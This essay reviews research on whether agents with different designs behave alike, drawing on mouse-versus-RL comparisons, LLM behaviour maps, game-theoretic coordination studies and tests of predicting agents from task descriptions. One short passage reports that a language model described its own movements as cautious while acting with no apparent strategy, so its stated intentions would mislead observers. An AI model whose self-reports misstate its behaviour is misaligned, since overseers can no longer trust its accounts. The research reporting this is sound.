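*Of Mice and Machines* directly compared how different learners behave. Eight thirsty mice had to cross a hexagonal arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them if it got close. A model-based algorithm called TDMPC-2 learned a simulated version of the task, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff of air. The mice succeeded 86% of the time and the artificial agent about 80%.

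These similar scores came from very different behaviour. The mice visited 77% of the arena and mostly kept to the walls, while the agent visited 21.3% and went straight for the goal. *Of Mice and Machines* also describes an agent modified to behave more like the mice.

| | Mice | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Trips that began with a wait | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
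| Average length in steps | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 |

This would be strong evidence against convergence if the mice and the agent had been maximising the same thing, but nobody knows how much a mouse dislikes a puff of air. The researchers made the reward and the penalty equal in size because water and air blasts are both fairly mild stimuli. That is a reasonable guess, but a different ratio might change the best policy.

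Suppose a fast route to the goal takes 7 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, while a cautious route takes 14 steps and succeeds 86% of the time. A failed trip ends with a puff of air at the last step. With a reward of 1 for success, a penalty of 1 for failure and a discount of 0.95 per step, the fast route is worth 0.42 and the cautious route 0.35. If the penalty is 3, they are worth 0.14 and 0.21. A mouse that dislikes the puff three times as much as it values the water should take the cautious route, even if it learns exactly as the machine does.

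The modified agent fits this explanation up to a point. The researchers multiplied the penalty by 200 in the experiences the agent learned from, and also changed the learning target to

r + γ · [Q(s′, π(s′)) − c · Var Q(s′, b)]

Here π(s′) is the action the policy would choose next, and "Var" is the variance of the estimated values across the possible actions b. This variance rises sharply when the predator appears, because one move may then be much worse than another. The weight c sets how strongly the agent avoids high-variance situations. Both changes alter what the agent maximises, and its behaviour became much more like that of the mice.

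But a different penalty may not fully explain the mice's behaviour. Multiplying the penalty by factors below 200 had little effect, and even at 200 the agent waited at the entrance only when the variance term was added. The mice also kept hugging the walls after they had mastered the task, which the researchers attribute to instinct. The rise to 86.1% looks more impressive than it is, because the measure counts only whether the agent and the mice had been to the same places, not how often. The researchers had also designed the changes with the mice's behaviour in mind.

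The study's language model, ChatGPT-4, described its movements as cautious, but it entered the arena with no apparent strategy. Its stated intentions would have misled an observer who relied on them.

### Direct measurements are scarce

Little or no work from 2025 and 2026 measures how often well-trained agents with different architectures or learning algorithms choose the same action. The closest studies compare the agents' internals, or describe their behaviour without measuring agreement.

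*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents trained on Atari games with four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN). The agents have identical networks, so the architecture can't explain any differences between them. But the paper compares the agents' attention, using the layer just before the choice of action. Agents can attend to different things and still choose the same action, so this comparison doesn't show whether they behave alike.

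*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) examines which places in a maze an agent represents as similar. DQN, which learns values, represented places similarly when they play equivalent roles in the maze. PPO, which adjusts its policy directly, did so when the best action is the same. The two algorithms also collect data differently, so the researchers added Deep Sarsa, which learns values like DQN but, like PPO, learns from its own current behaviour. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference.

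In the cliff task, by contrast, Sarsa and Q-learning behave differently although both learn values. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but this is a reason not to assume that agents with similar internals will act alike. Adding an intermediate design to a comparison can also show which part of a design causes a difference in behaviour.

Two studies describe behaviour directly, but informally. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), versions of PPO with different networks learned to break into a simulated computer network. Every action carried a penalty, which was smaller for scans than for attacks. The version with a transformer never scanned. One version without a recurrent network learned to match some of its attacks to what it had discovered, but still tried others one after another. Only one version learned a policy that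 the researchers considered optimal. Because the versions differed in how well they had learned the task, the study can't show whether equally good agents would act alike.

The same problem affects *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025). When objects surrounded an agent without memory, it sometimes got stuck, while an agent with memory tried various ways out. The researchers saw this in replayed episodes but did not measure it. The agent with memory also scored better.

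The tools to test directly whether agents with different designs behave alike already exist. One measure that Fujikawa and colleagues use for agents built on language models is how often two agents choose different first actions from the same starting state. Any such figure needs to be compared with the variation between seeds, which Hussing and colleagues measured, because even two runs of the same design may agree no more often than chance, as Liu found in CartPole.

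The Sokoban agents would be a good place to start. Four designs with three runs each give 12 pairs within a design and 54 pairs between designs. There are 15,400 ways to divide twelve agents into four groups of three, so a permutation test across all four designs could detect an effect that a test of only two designs would miss. The experimenter should also report agreement separately for levels that all twelve agents solve.

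A second test would be to train a predictor on recordings of one agent's play and then use it to predict another's. If it predicts an agent of a different design almost as well as it predicts another run of the same design, the design makes little difference to that predictor. A large drop in accuracy would mean that what it learned was specific to the first design, even if all the agents solve the same levels.

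## Comparing agents built on language models

A language model that acts as an agent usually has not been trained on the task. It reads a description of the rules, and a program called the *harness* passes it new observations and carries out the actions it chooses. The harness may also shorten the history or prompt the model for a plan before each action, so both the model and the harness are part of the agent's design.

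Agents trained from scratch share little apart from the task and perhaps the algorithm, but language models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. This makes agreement between language models weaker evidence that the task determines behaviour. For example, if two of them both turn left where two corridors are equally long, the task can't be the reason, but a habit picked up from that text could be. If models do equally well but behave differently despite the shared text, that is stronger evidence that the task doesn't determine behaviour than the same difference between agents trained from scratch.

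### Comparing models without running them

Fujikawa and colleagues compare agents using *reference trajectories*, which are recordings of a few agents doing a task. At each step, they show every model the recorded history so far and note the probability it gives to the next recorded action. A model's coordinates on their Agent Behavior Map are the logarithms of these probabilities, minus the model's average log probability.

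Suppose a recording has three steps, and three models give these probabilities to the recorded actions:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

B's probabilities are all half of A's, so subtracting the averages puts A and B at the same point. A and C have the same average but disagree about which actions are likely, and the distance between them (the root mean square of the differences) is 1.7. Two policies at the same point can still differ. At step 1, for example, B gives 60% of its probability to actions other than the recorded one, while A gives them only 20%.

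For agents that are already close, the distance gives an estimate of the KL divergence. Let p and q be the probabilities two agents give to an action, and let Y = log(p/q). The average of Y over the first agent's actions is the KL divergence. The average of e^(−Y), which equals q/p, is exactly 1, because the second agent's probabilities add up to 1. When Y is small, e^(−Y) is about 1 − Y + Y²/2, so

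KL = E[Y] ≈ ½ · E[Y²]

In the earlier example of two runs at temperature 1, Y is 0.1 for one action and −0.1 for the other. The formula gives 0.005, which matches the direct calculation. Adding up the steps of an episode gives T/2 times the squared distance on the map, where T is the average episode length.

The estimate gets worse when the agents differ a lot, or when their own play would take them into situations missing from the recordings. To see how much this matters, Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight models on 988 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and had each model score all the others' trajectories. The map ranked the 28 pairs in nearly the same order as the measured KL divergence (rank correlation 0.95), so it can show which agents are most alike. But it can't show how alike they are, because its estimates were typically 7.5 times too high and adding more recordings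 didn't reduce the error.

### Do neighbours on the map act alike?

The main experiment placed 100 models on a map made from 500 ALFWorld recordings. The method needs probabilities that many commercial services don't provide, so all the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The researchers then ran every model once on new tasks in ALFWorld and three other environments: TextWorld (another text game), BFCL (calling software functions) and MiniWoB++ (simple web pages).

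They compared the resulting action sequences in four ways, including how many edits would turn one sequence into the other and whether two models made the same first move. The table shows the results of the edit comparison in ALFWorld. Each figure is the number of standard deviations by which a model's behaviour was closer to that of five chosen models than to that of the rest.

| How the five models were chosen | Extra similarity |
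|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.40 |
| Same family | 0.62 |
| Similar success rate | 0.65 |
| Nearest on the map | 0.88 |
| Nearest on the map, other families only | 0.60 |

On one task, for example, the researchers compared a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model with its five nearest neighbours on the map and the five models closest to it in size. All eleven solved the task. Four of the five map neighbours took the same short route as the Gemma model, while three of the five models of similar size took longer ones.

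Strong models might act alike only because they all find the shortest solution, so the researchers subtracted the similarity that success rates and model sizes would predict. In ALFWorld, map neighbours were still more alike than other models by 0.61 standard deviations, or 0.31 when the neighbours came only from other families. In the other three environments, the remaining similarity was weak, and on some measures disappeared or reversed.

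This is mixed evidence for the Rational Agent Hypothesis. Models from different families can act alike for reasons other than being equally good. But the map also detects differences among equally successful models, which would hardly differ if success left only a narrow class of behaviours. Models in different families may have been trained on the same text, and the study can't separate that influence from the task's. With only one run per task, it also can't measure how much a model varies between runs, so some of the measured differences would probably appear between two runs of the same model.

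The harness affects an agent's position too. In a separate experiment with 12 models, adding two harness components usually shifted a model in about the direction predicted from their separate effects. The median cosine between the predicted and actual shifts, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.90 on a tool-use benchmark but only 0.63 in ALFWorld. An observer may therefore be able to predict roughly what a new combination of components will do, but only after learning which components the agent has.

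### When rational players can disagree

In a game with other players, an agent's best action depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A game can have several equilibria, and they may involve very different behaviour.

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other loses 5. If both defect, each gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

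Repeating the game adds other equilibria. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. With a discount factor of γ, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting brings 5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good if γ is 0.4 or more. But if both players always defect, neither gains by changing alone, so mutual defection is an equilibrium too. An observer who knows that both players are rational still can't tell whether they will cooperate.

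In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading language models. They found that model families reacted in opposite ways to identical instructions to be rational. This may be because some models take "rational" to mean protecting their own payoff, while others take it to mean reaching the result that is best for both players.

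The study also examined why models seem to cooperate more with copies of themselves. Models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own, so cooperation depended on the expected match rather than on whether the other player was a copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure the other will make the same choice gets a payoff of 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

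After seeing a model act in five to ten scenarios, Cuhel and colleagues could explain about half the variation in its behaviour in new ones (an average R² of 0.51, and up to 0.70). This suggests that models have stable habits, but an observer has to see some of a model's decisions to learn them.

Other studies find that models from the same developer often share these habits. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, even against hostile opponents that exploited them. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also found consistent strategic behaviour within model families, in a study of six models playing the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors.

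*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found the pattern in its title. This is roughly what one would expect if models agree in games with a clear best reply and differ in games without one. But the models may also behave differently because they have different goals, as with the mice and the puff of air. A model may pursue something other than points, since the payoffs in a prompt are not the rewards that shaped it in training, and its developer may have trained it to be considerate.

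### Three nearly interchangeable players

Rock-paper-scissors largely avoids this problem because one player wins only if the other loses. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3, since an opponent could exploit any pattern.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play 300-round games against 15 programmed opponents and compared the models with people who had faced the same opponents. Every opponent had patterns that a player could exploit, so random play was far from the best reply.

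The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code to improve its score, to write a program for each player that predicted that player's next move from the game so far. They treated the human players as one group. For each player they kept the simplest program that was almost as accurate as the best one. To compare two players, they refitted the numerical settings of one player's program to the other's games and tested its predictions.

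*Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a summary of the study, gives the scores for predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves. Each score is roughly the typical probability the program assigned to the move the model made.

| Program developed for | Score on Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.507 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.506 |
| People | 0.476 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.403 |
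| Equilibrium play (random moves) | 0.333 |

The programs for the first three models were also almost interchangeable when predicting the other two; the largest gap was 0.017. These three models won more often than people did, mainly because they found the opponents' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a weaker model, won less often as the games went on. The strong players were therefore more like each other than like the weak one, as the hypothesis would predict.

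The similarity is weaker than it appears in the table. Because the researchers refitted the settings, the same program could describe both a player who often repeats moves and one who rarely does. Two of the three similar models also came from Google, and the program for GPT-5.1 kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits than the programs for the Gemini models.

The last row of the table matters most to an observer. Someone who expected equilibrium play would have predicted these models' moves no better than chance. The models played to beat particular opponents, so predicting their moves required knowing who those opponents were.

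### Do reasoning agents approach an equilibrium?

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that reasoning agents will approach a Nash equilibrium if they play the same game together for long enough. The agents must learn from past rounds how the others play, and eventually choose nearly the best reply to what they have learned.

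Language models choose partly at random, so they don't reliably pick the best reply. Kang instead assumes that an agent draws one guess about the opponent's strategy, with probability equal to its current belief in that guess, and plays the best reply to it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from acting on a single guess instead of the whole belief is at most

1 − Σ p²

where each p is the agent's belief in one possible strategy. This is the chance that two independent guesses would differ. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 the limit is 0.18, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. As the agent becomes sure of the opponent's real strategy, the loss shrinks to zero. Once all the agents predict each other correctly and reply almost optimally, they are close to an equilibrium.

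The proof assumes that the game goes on forever and that every player sees all past actions. Each agent must also begin with a finite list of possible strategies that includes the opponent's real one, and the other strategies on the list must make detectably different predictions from the real one. These requirements may be hard to meet when the opponent is an unfamiliar agent from another company. The proof also does not cover games like rock-paper-scissors, where no equilibrium consists of fixed moves.

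Kang tested the idea by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five games for 200 rounds each. When the model chose its actions directly, play in late rounds matched an equilibrium at most 65% of the time, and never in two of the games. When Kang prompted it to predict the opponent's next move first, play matched an equilibrium 100% of the time in all five games.

But this test counted any equilibrium as a success, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection would pass. When Kang then told both copies to expect a particular cooperative equilibrium, the predict-first prompt worked in only one of the five games. A more elaborate procedure, which simulated how different strategies would play out over many rounds, followed the chosen equilibrium at least 92% of the time in every game.

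This is fairly good evidence that a suitable procedure can bring a model's play close to an equilibrium, but it doesn't explain how independently developed agents would choose the same equilibrium. Both players were also copies of one model, which probably made it easier for each to guess the other's strategy.

### Why coordination is hard

Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor. Each can keep to its own left or right, and they pass safely only if both choose the same side. The table shows the reward they share.

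| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First robot keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

One company trains its robots together, and they learn to keep left. Another company's robots learn to keep right. Robots always get the highest possible reward when they meet others from their own company (*self-play*), but get nothing when they meet robots from the other company (*cross-play*).

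If a share q of companies settle on keeping left, two robots from randomly chosen companies pass safely with probability q² + (1 − q)². This probability is 50% when q is 0.5 and 82% when q is 0.9. An observer who knows only the rules must guess which side a robot will keep to, even if nearly every company has chosen the same side.

Agents that choose differently here lose the whole reward, whereas in the earlier example of two equally long corridors different choices did no harm. This happens even though each company's robots are optimal by the company's own tests. An experimenter therefore has to pair agents from different developers with each other to find out whether they are compatible.

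### A cat, a dog and a light

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) studies how well language models cooperate with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. In one of its games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, tries to guess which. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both without penalty. She can also remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and earns 0.5 if he declines to guess. The players share all rewards.

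"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" would work equally well, if only the players had agreed on one. Suppose Alice believes that Bob shares her interpretation with probability p, and that he will guess. Using the light is then worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so the light is better only if p is above 0.75. When p is 0.5, the light is worth 0 on average, which is less than ending the game at once. Without any agreement, Alice should remove the wall.

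Most of the leading models in the study didn't do this reliably, and pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for a cat, which worked when it played with copies of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini noted in its written reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, but used the light anyway. GPT-5.2 interpreted "light on" as naturally meaning a dog, and guessed wrong.

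Some models did badly even when paired with copies of themselves. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, and 53% of their games failed. Others turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. Greater ability and longer reasoning helped some models and hurt others, so there is little reason to expect that better models will automatically coordinate better.

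Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made the problem worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of games without this hint and about 5% with it. In the rest of the games with the hint, it turned the light on for both animals.

A shared instruction worked much better. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, the models consistently removed the wall. In a ten-round version of the game, where players had time to establish a convention, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast scored 95.8 without the instruction but only 50 with it, because they lost points by taking the safe option every round. The agents behaved more alike because of the instruction, not because of the task.

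### Rewording the same game

Hayler and colleagues also changed the wording of the cat-and-dog game without changing its rules or rewards. In one version, Alice chose between a red light and a blue light instead of on and off. In another, the whole description was in German. An agent that considered only the rules and rewards would choose the same way in every version.

Several models' choices changed with the details of the prompt. With red and blue lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often. Qwen3-14B instead ended the game early more often, especially in German. An observer would therefore need the exact prompt to predict an agent's choice, because a correct summary of the game could leave out a detail that affects it.

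Wording matters partly because models use it to choose conventions. The researchers also asked models to write programs that played both roles. Many of these programs put the animals in alphabetical order and matched "cat", the first animal, with the first setting of the light. But some put "on" before "off", so "light on" meant a cat, while others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so "light off" meant a cat. Translation can also reverse the order of the animals, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

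Such habits sometimes help. In a small card game with two equally good conventions, programs from different models coordinated almost perfectly because the labels led them all to pair action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. Earlier coordination algorithms can't use the labels, so they take a safe option with a lower reward.

The original version of that card game has only one best strategy, which pairs A with 2 and C with 1. The models coordinated worse in this version because some chose the best strategy and others followed alphabetical order, although by the earlier calculations for small tasks, they should have found it easier to agree. Models also differed in a game where players had to choose the same lever. One lever had the highest reward, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose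 the highest reward. So even when a task has a single best policy, its wording can lead agents to choose something else.

An experimenter can check for this by giving each agent its own random labels for the actions. If two agents agree under shared labels but not under separate ones, the agreement came from the labels. Hayler and colleagues used a similar method in another lever game, numbering the levers in a different random order for each player.

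### Similar internals, different behaviour

Researchers also compare models by their *representations*, the internal numbers a model computes from an image or text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these representations become more alike as models improve, because the models are all learning about the same world. They tested this by checking whether two models place the same items close together. Between language and vision models, the similarity grew with ability but reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

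Even a perfect score wouldn't show that two models act alike. Suppose two models playing Alice compute the same internal number, which is positive for a cat and negative for a dog. One turns the light on when the number is positive, and the other when it is negative. Their representations are identical, but they never choose the same action. An Agent Behavior Map could distinguish them because its coordinates come from action probabilities.

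## Predicting actions from a task description

Differences between agents limit how accurately anyone can predict their actions from the task description alone, so a score of 80% may be poor on one task and the best possible on another.

### The prediction ceiling

The *prediction ceiling* is the highest accuracy that any observer could reach with the information given. To calculate it for the task description alone, imagine a large number of trained agents, and let m(a | s) be the share of their visits to state s in which they take action a. An observer who predicts action b in that state is right with probability m(b | s), so the best prediction is the most common action. If d(s) is the share of all steps that the agents spend in state s, the ceiling is

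C = Σₛ d(s) · maxₐ m(a | s)

Suppose that in 80% of steps there is only one sensible action, and every agent takes it. In the other 20%, seven agents in ten go left and three go right. The best an observer can do is always to predict "left" at these choices, which gives

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94

An observer can predict at most 94% of individual steps correctly. For five steps in a row, the maximum is about 73% (0.94⁵) if errors are independent. At the only step with a real choice, it is 70%. An observer who scores 94% knows only that most agents go left, although the score may suggest an almost perfect understanding of the agent.

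Errors are often not independent. If each agent always turns the same way, the observer is right about the same 70% of agents at every choice and wrong about the rest. Over twenty steps that include four choices, the chance of predicting every step correctly is 70%, but a calculation that assumes independent errors gives 29%. It is therefore better to measure accuracy over whole sequences than to calculate it from single steps.

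The ceiling would also be 94% if every agent chose at random each time, going left with probability 0.7. An agent's past choices would then not help predict its next one, whereas one observed choice is enough to predict an agent with a fixed habit.

The current state can also reveal an earlier choice. An observer who sees an agent halfway down the left corridor doesn't have to guess which corridor it took. Asking the observer to predict the whole route from the starting state avoids giving credit for such easy predictions.

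With few agents, an experimenter can easily overestimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy. Suppose agents are equally likely to go left or right, so the true ceiling is 50%. Among any three agents, at least two go the same way, and the more common direction accounts for 75% of them on average. The experimenter can avoid this bias by finding the most common action among some agents and measuring how often other agents take it.

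Observers can also give probabilities instead of a single action. In the example, the best forecast at a choice is 70% left and 30% right, which has an average loss (−log p) of 0.61. An observer who is certain of "left" has the same accuracy but an infinite loss, because some agents go right. Scoring probabilities therefore tests whether the observer knows that the agents differ.

### How to run the test

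1. Write the task description. It should include the states, actions, transition rules, reward and discount factor, and what the agent can see and remember. Leave out anything learned from watching agents, such as "the car has to back up first". For an agent built on a language model, include the exact prompt.
2. If the observer is a language model, change the layout or the numbers of any well-known task, because the model may have read a published solution.
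3. Withhold all history and collect the predictions before running the agents. The strictest method is to ask for a complete policy, written as a program or a table. The alternative is to choose the states in advance and ask about each one in a separate conversation, in random order, so that the observer can't reconstruct an episode.
4. Run several agents of each design and record what they do in those states.
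5. Compare the observer's accuracy with chance, with a rule that always names the most common action, and with an optimal policy computed from the task's rules. Report the real choices separately from the forced steps.
6. Add history in stages (one step, five steps, a whole episode, several episodes), and measure the accuracy again each time.

The gain from history measures what the description left out only if the observer had already worked out everything the description implied. The computed optimal policy helps to check whether the observer had done so. The table shows four possible results, with invented accuracy figures.

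| Optimal policy | Observer with description | Observer with history | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 92% | 93% | The description was enough. |
| 93% | 60% | 92% | The description was enough, but the observer couldn't work out the best actions and learned them from the history. |
| 70% | 69% | 95% | The agents have regular habits that the description doesn't explain. |
| 70% | 69% | 70% | The agents act partly at random, or the observer can't use the history. |

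If several policies are optimal, the experimenter has to either choose one for the comparison before seeing the agents, or count any optimal action as a match and report that choice. The second method gives a higher score but doesn't measure how well an observer can predict a particular action.

### What language models predicted in 2024

Lu and colleagues carried out part of this procedure with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. They recorded trained agents on four classic control problems and three tasks in which a robot arm moves an object. This gave them about 2,000 states to ask about. Each prompt contained a task description, the agent's most recent states, actions and rewards, and a question such as what the agent would do next.

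The table shows average accuracy for three of the models. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link chain by turning the joint in the middle. In Pendulum, the agent can apply any turning force within a range, which the researchers divided into ten bins.

| Task | Chance | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 33% | 81% | 69% | 87% |
| Acrobot | 33% | 46% | 45% | 65% |
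| Pendulum | 10% | 17% | 4% | 12% |

Accuracy was well above chance in MountainCar but fell on harder tasks, and all the models did badly on the robot arm, whose actions have four parts. The form of the question also affected accuracy. In Pendulum, GPT-3.5 reached at most 39% when asked to name the bin, but up to 57% when asked for a number that the researchers then binned.

In MountainCar, predicting that the agent will repeat its last action is a stronger baseline than chance. If an agent changes its action five times in 100 steps, this baseline is right about 95% of the time, which would beat every model in the table.

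The main results come from prompts that included history, so they don't show how well the description works alone. The researchers did run some prompts without history, mostly to measure what history adds. In MountainCar, GPT-3.5's mistakes around step 40 disappeared with a longer history, but those near the flag remained. The best history length was five steps or fewer in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task for which they report one, and it was zero for Llama 3 70B in Acrobot.

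They also did the reverse, keeping the history but removing the task description. Performance fell on most measures in both MountainCar and Acrobot. This is good evidence that the models used the description to interpret the history instead of just continuing a pattern of numbers. It doesn't show that the models could have predicted well from the description alone.

The models were much worse at predicting what an action would do. The researchers asked them whether each part of the next state would rise, fall or stay the same. On average, the best of these three models got every part right in 41% of MountainCar steps and less than 1% of Acrobot steps. A model that can't work out the effects of actions can hardly calculate which action is best. The researchers suspect that everyday knowledge of cars and hills helped the models in MountainCar, and that the harder tasks needed more specialised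 knowledge.

### Predicting the best action instead of the agent's

An observer asked what an agent will do may instead predict what it should do. To check for this, Lu and colleagues asked each model to accept or reject a proposed action at 50 steps in MountainCar. They compared the answers with the agent's actual choices and also had a person judge whether the answers were correct.

| Model | Correct according to the person | Correct according to the agent's actions |
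|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 52% |

The two strongest models did slightly better by the person's standard. The researchers suggest that larger models may have firmer beliefs about how an optimal agent behaves, and so sometimes propose a better action than the agent took. For GPT-4o, however, the difference is only about two steps out of 50.

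A statistical test found no significant difference between the two kinds of scoring (p = 0.45). The researchers took this as a sign that the agent's behaviour was near-optimal, or at least acceptable to the person. But the test compared only four pairs of percentages, one for each model, and the differences went in both directions. They varied so much that the average difference would have had to reach about 12 percentage points to be significant. The test therefore can't show that the two kinds of scoring agree, or that the models don't assume optimality.

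The prompt template for these questions described the agent as "optimally trained", which may also have led the models to assume that it would act optimally. Repeating the experiment without those words would show how much of the effect came from them.

A more direct test would use states in which the agent doesn't take the best action. Suppose an agent acts optimally in 90% of states. An observer who always predicts the optimal action is right in those states and wrong in all the others. Another observer might also score 90% overall but correctly predict half of the agent's mistakes, which would require knowing something about the agent as well as the task.

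Dennett's intentional stance works by assuming optimality, so the assumption isn't necessarily a fault. It causes fewer wrong predictions as agents improve, as long as there is a single best action. Most of GPT-4o's reasoning errors in these 50 steps involved missing information, such as exactly when the car had enough speed to change direction. Near that point, two actions can be almost equally good, so trained agents may disagree there too.

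### Giving the observer a record of behaviour

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, condense an agent's history into rules. They train a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, to copy the agent's choices. They then give a language model the questions and answers that led to the current action, a short description of the environment and some worked examples, but not the agent's reward function.

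They tested this with GPT-4 in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Each agent followed one of two scripts. "Rescue" agents cleared rubble and helped victims as they found them, while "Search" agents explored first. The table gives the average accuracy in predicting an agent's next action, with 60 cases per figure.

| Information about the agent's behaviour | Rescue | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No record of past behaviour | 67% | 48% |
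| Examples of states and actions | 73% | 37% |
| Path through the decision tree | 68% | 88% |

The record of behaviour added little to the description of the Rescue agents, because most people would expect a rescuer to clear rubble on sight. The Search agents ignored rubble they could see, and the decision path helped a great deal because it showed that they were checking only for unexplored rooms.

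Some cases were ambiguous because either script could have led to the agent's current situation. Without a record of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 was right in 80% of these cases for Rescue agents and 30% for Search agents. The average of 55% is about what an observer would score if it couldn't tell apart two equally common agents that call for different predictions. The samples were small, though, and because the agents were scripted, the results can't show whether training would make agents choose the same strategy.

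An observer can also predict an agent correctly without understanding it. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), which used the same approach, predictions were 80–90% accurate. Some of the agents walked a fixed north–south route. The language model recognised the pattern and predicted the next move, but couldn't explain why the agents followed that route.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, go further and try to reconstruct the agent's program. Their method, ROTE, gives a language model a record of what an agent observed and did, but not its reward. The language model writes many short Python programs that might have produced this behaviour. ROTE then weights each program λ by how well it fits the history h:

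p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) · Πₜ p(aₜ | oₜ, λ)

Here p(λ) is the program's weight before considering the history, and the product runs over the observed actions aₜ, given the observations oₜ. Each program predicts one action per step, and to allow for errors, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six actions and an ε of 0.1, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02. After 20 steps, a program that was right every time has gained a factor of (0.9/0.02)², or about 2,000, over one that was wrong twice.

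For an observer with no history, the product in the formula has no terms, so only the initial weights p(λ) count. Such an observer reaches the prediction ceiling if these weights favour the action most common among trained agents in each state.

In a grid game where agents followed ten handwritten scripts, ROTE predicted their actions better than a language model asked directly for the next action. The researchers found no significant difference between ROTE's accuracy and human observers' accuracy. They then had people act out the scripts, and ROTE again predicted the next action about as well as human observers did. It predicted repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, better than people did, but it did worse than them on some tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A statement of the goal might have helped most on those tasks.

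Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE on language model agents that did chores in a simulated home. It predicted an agent's next action, from 19 high-level options, more accurately than any other method they tried. Together, these experiments show that an observer can learn a lot about an agent from a short history, even without knowing its reward.

### Writing a policy from the task alone

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) show in *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?* how much of a good policy a language model can derive from a task description, though they weren't trying to predict other agents. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the reward code and a description of the states and actions, but not the transition rules, which determine how actions change the state.

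The PromptPO method has the model write ten policies as Python programs. The researchers run them all, report the results of the best one to the model, and ask it for better programs in the next round. In 15 of 19 environments, the final program earned at least as much reward as the best standard reinforcement learning algorithm they tried.

PromptPO was weakest where the agent had to control the forces on a simulated robot's joints, falling short of the standard algorithms in four of six such tasks. It did well on robot-arm tasks where each action moves the hand, perhaps because hand movements are easier to reason about in words.

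Some of the tasks were newly generated grids with unfamiliar types of cell, such as cells that sometimes send the agent back to the start. The model wasn't given the effects of each type, so its programs estimated them from experience and then planned a route, for example by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. On three of the five grids, the programs did as well as the best trained agents, and the best program came from the first round.

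Even a first-round result depends on more than the task description, because the researchers ran ten programs and picked the one with the highest return. An observer in a prediction test would have to choose one program before seeing any returns.

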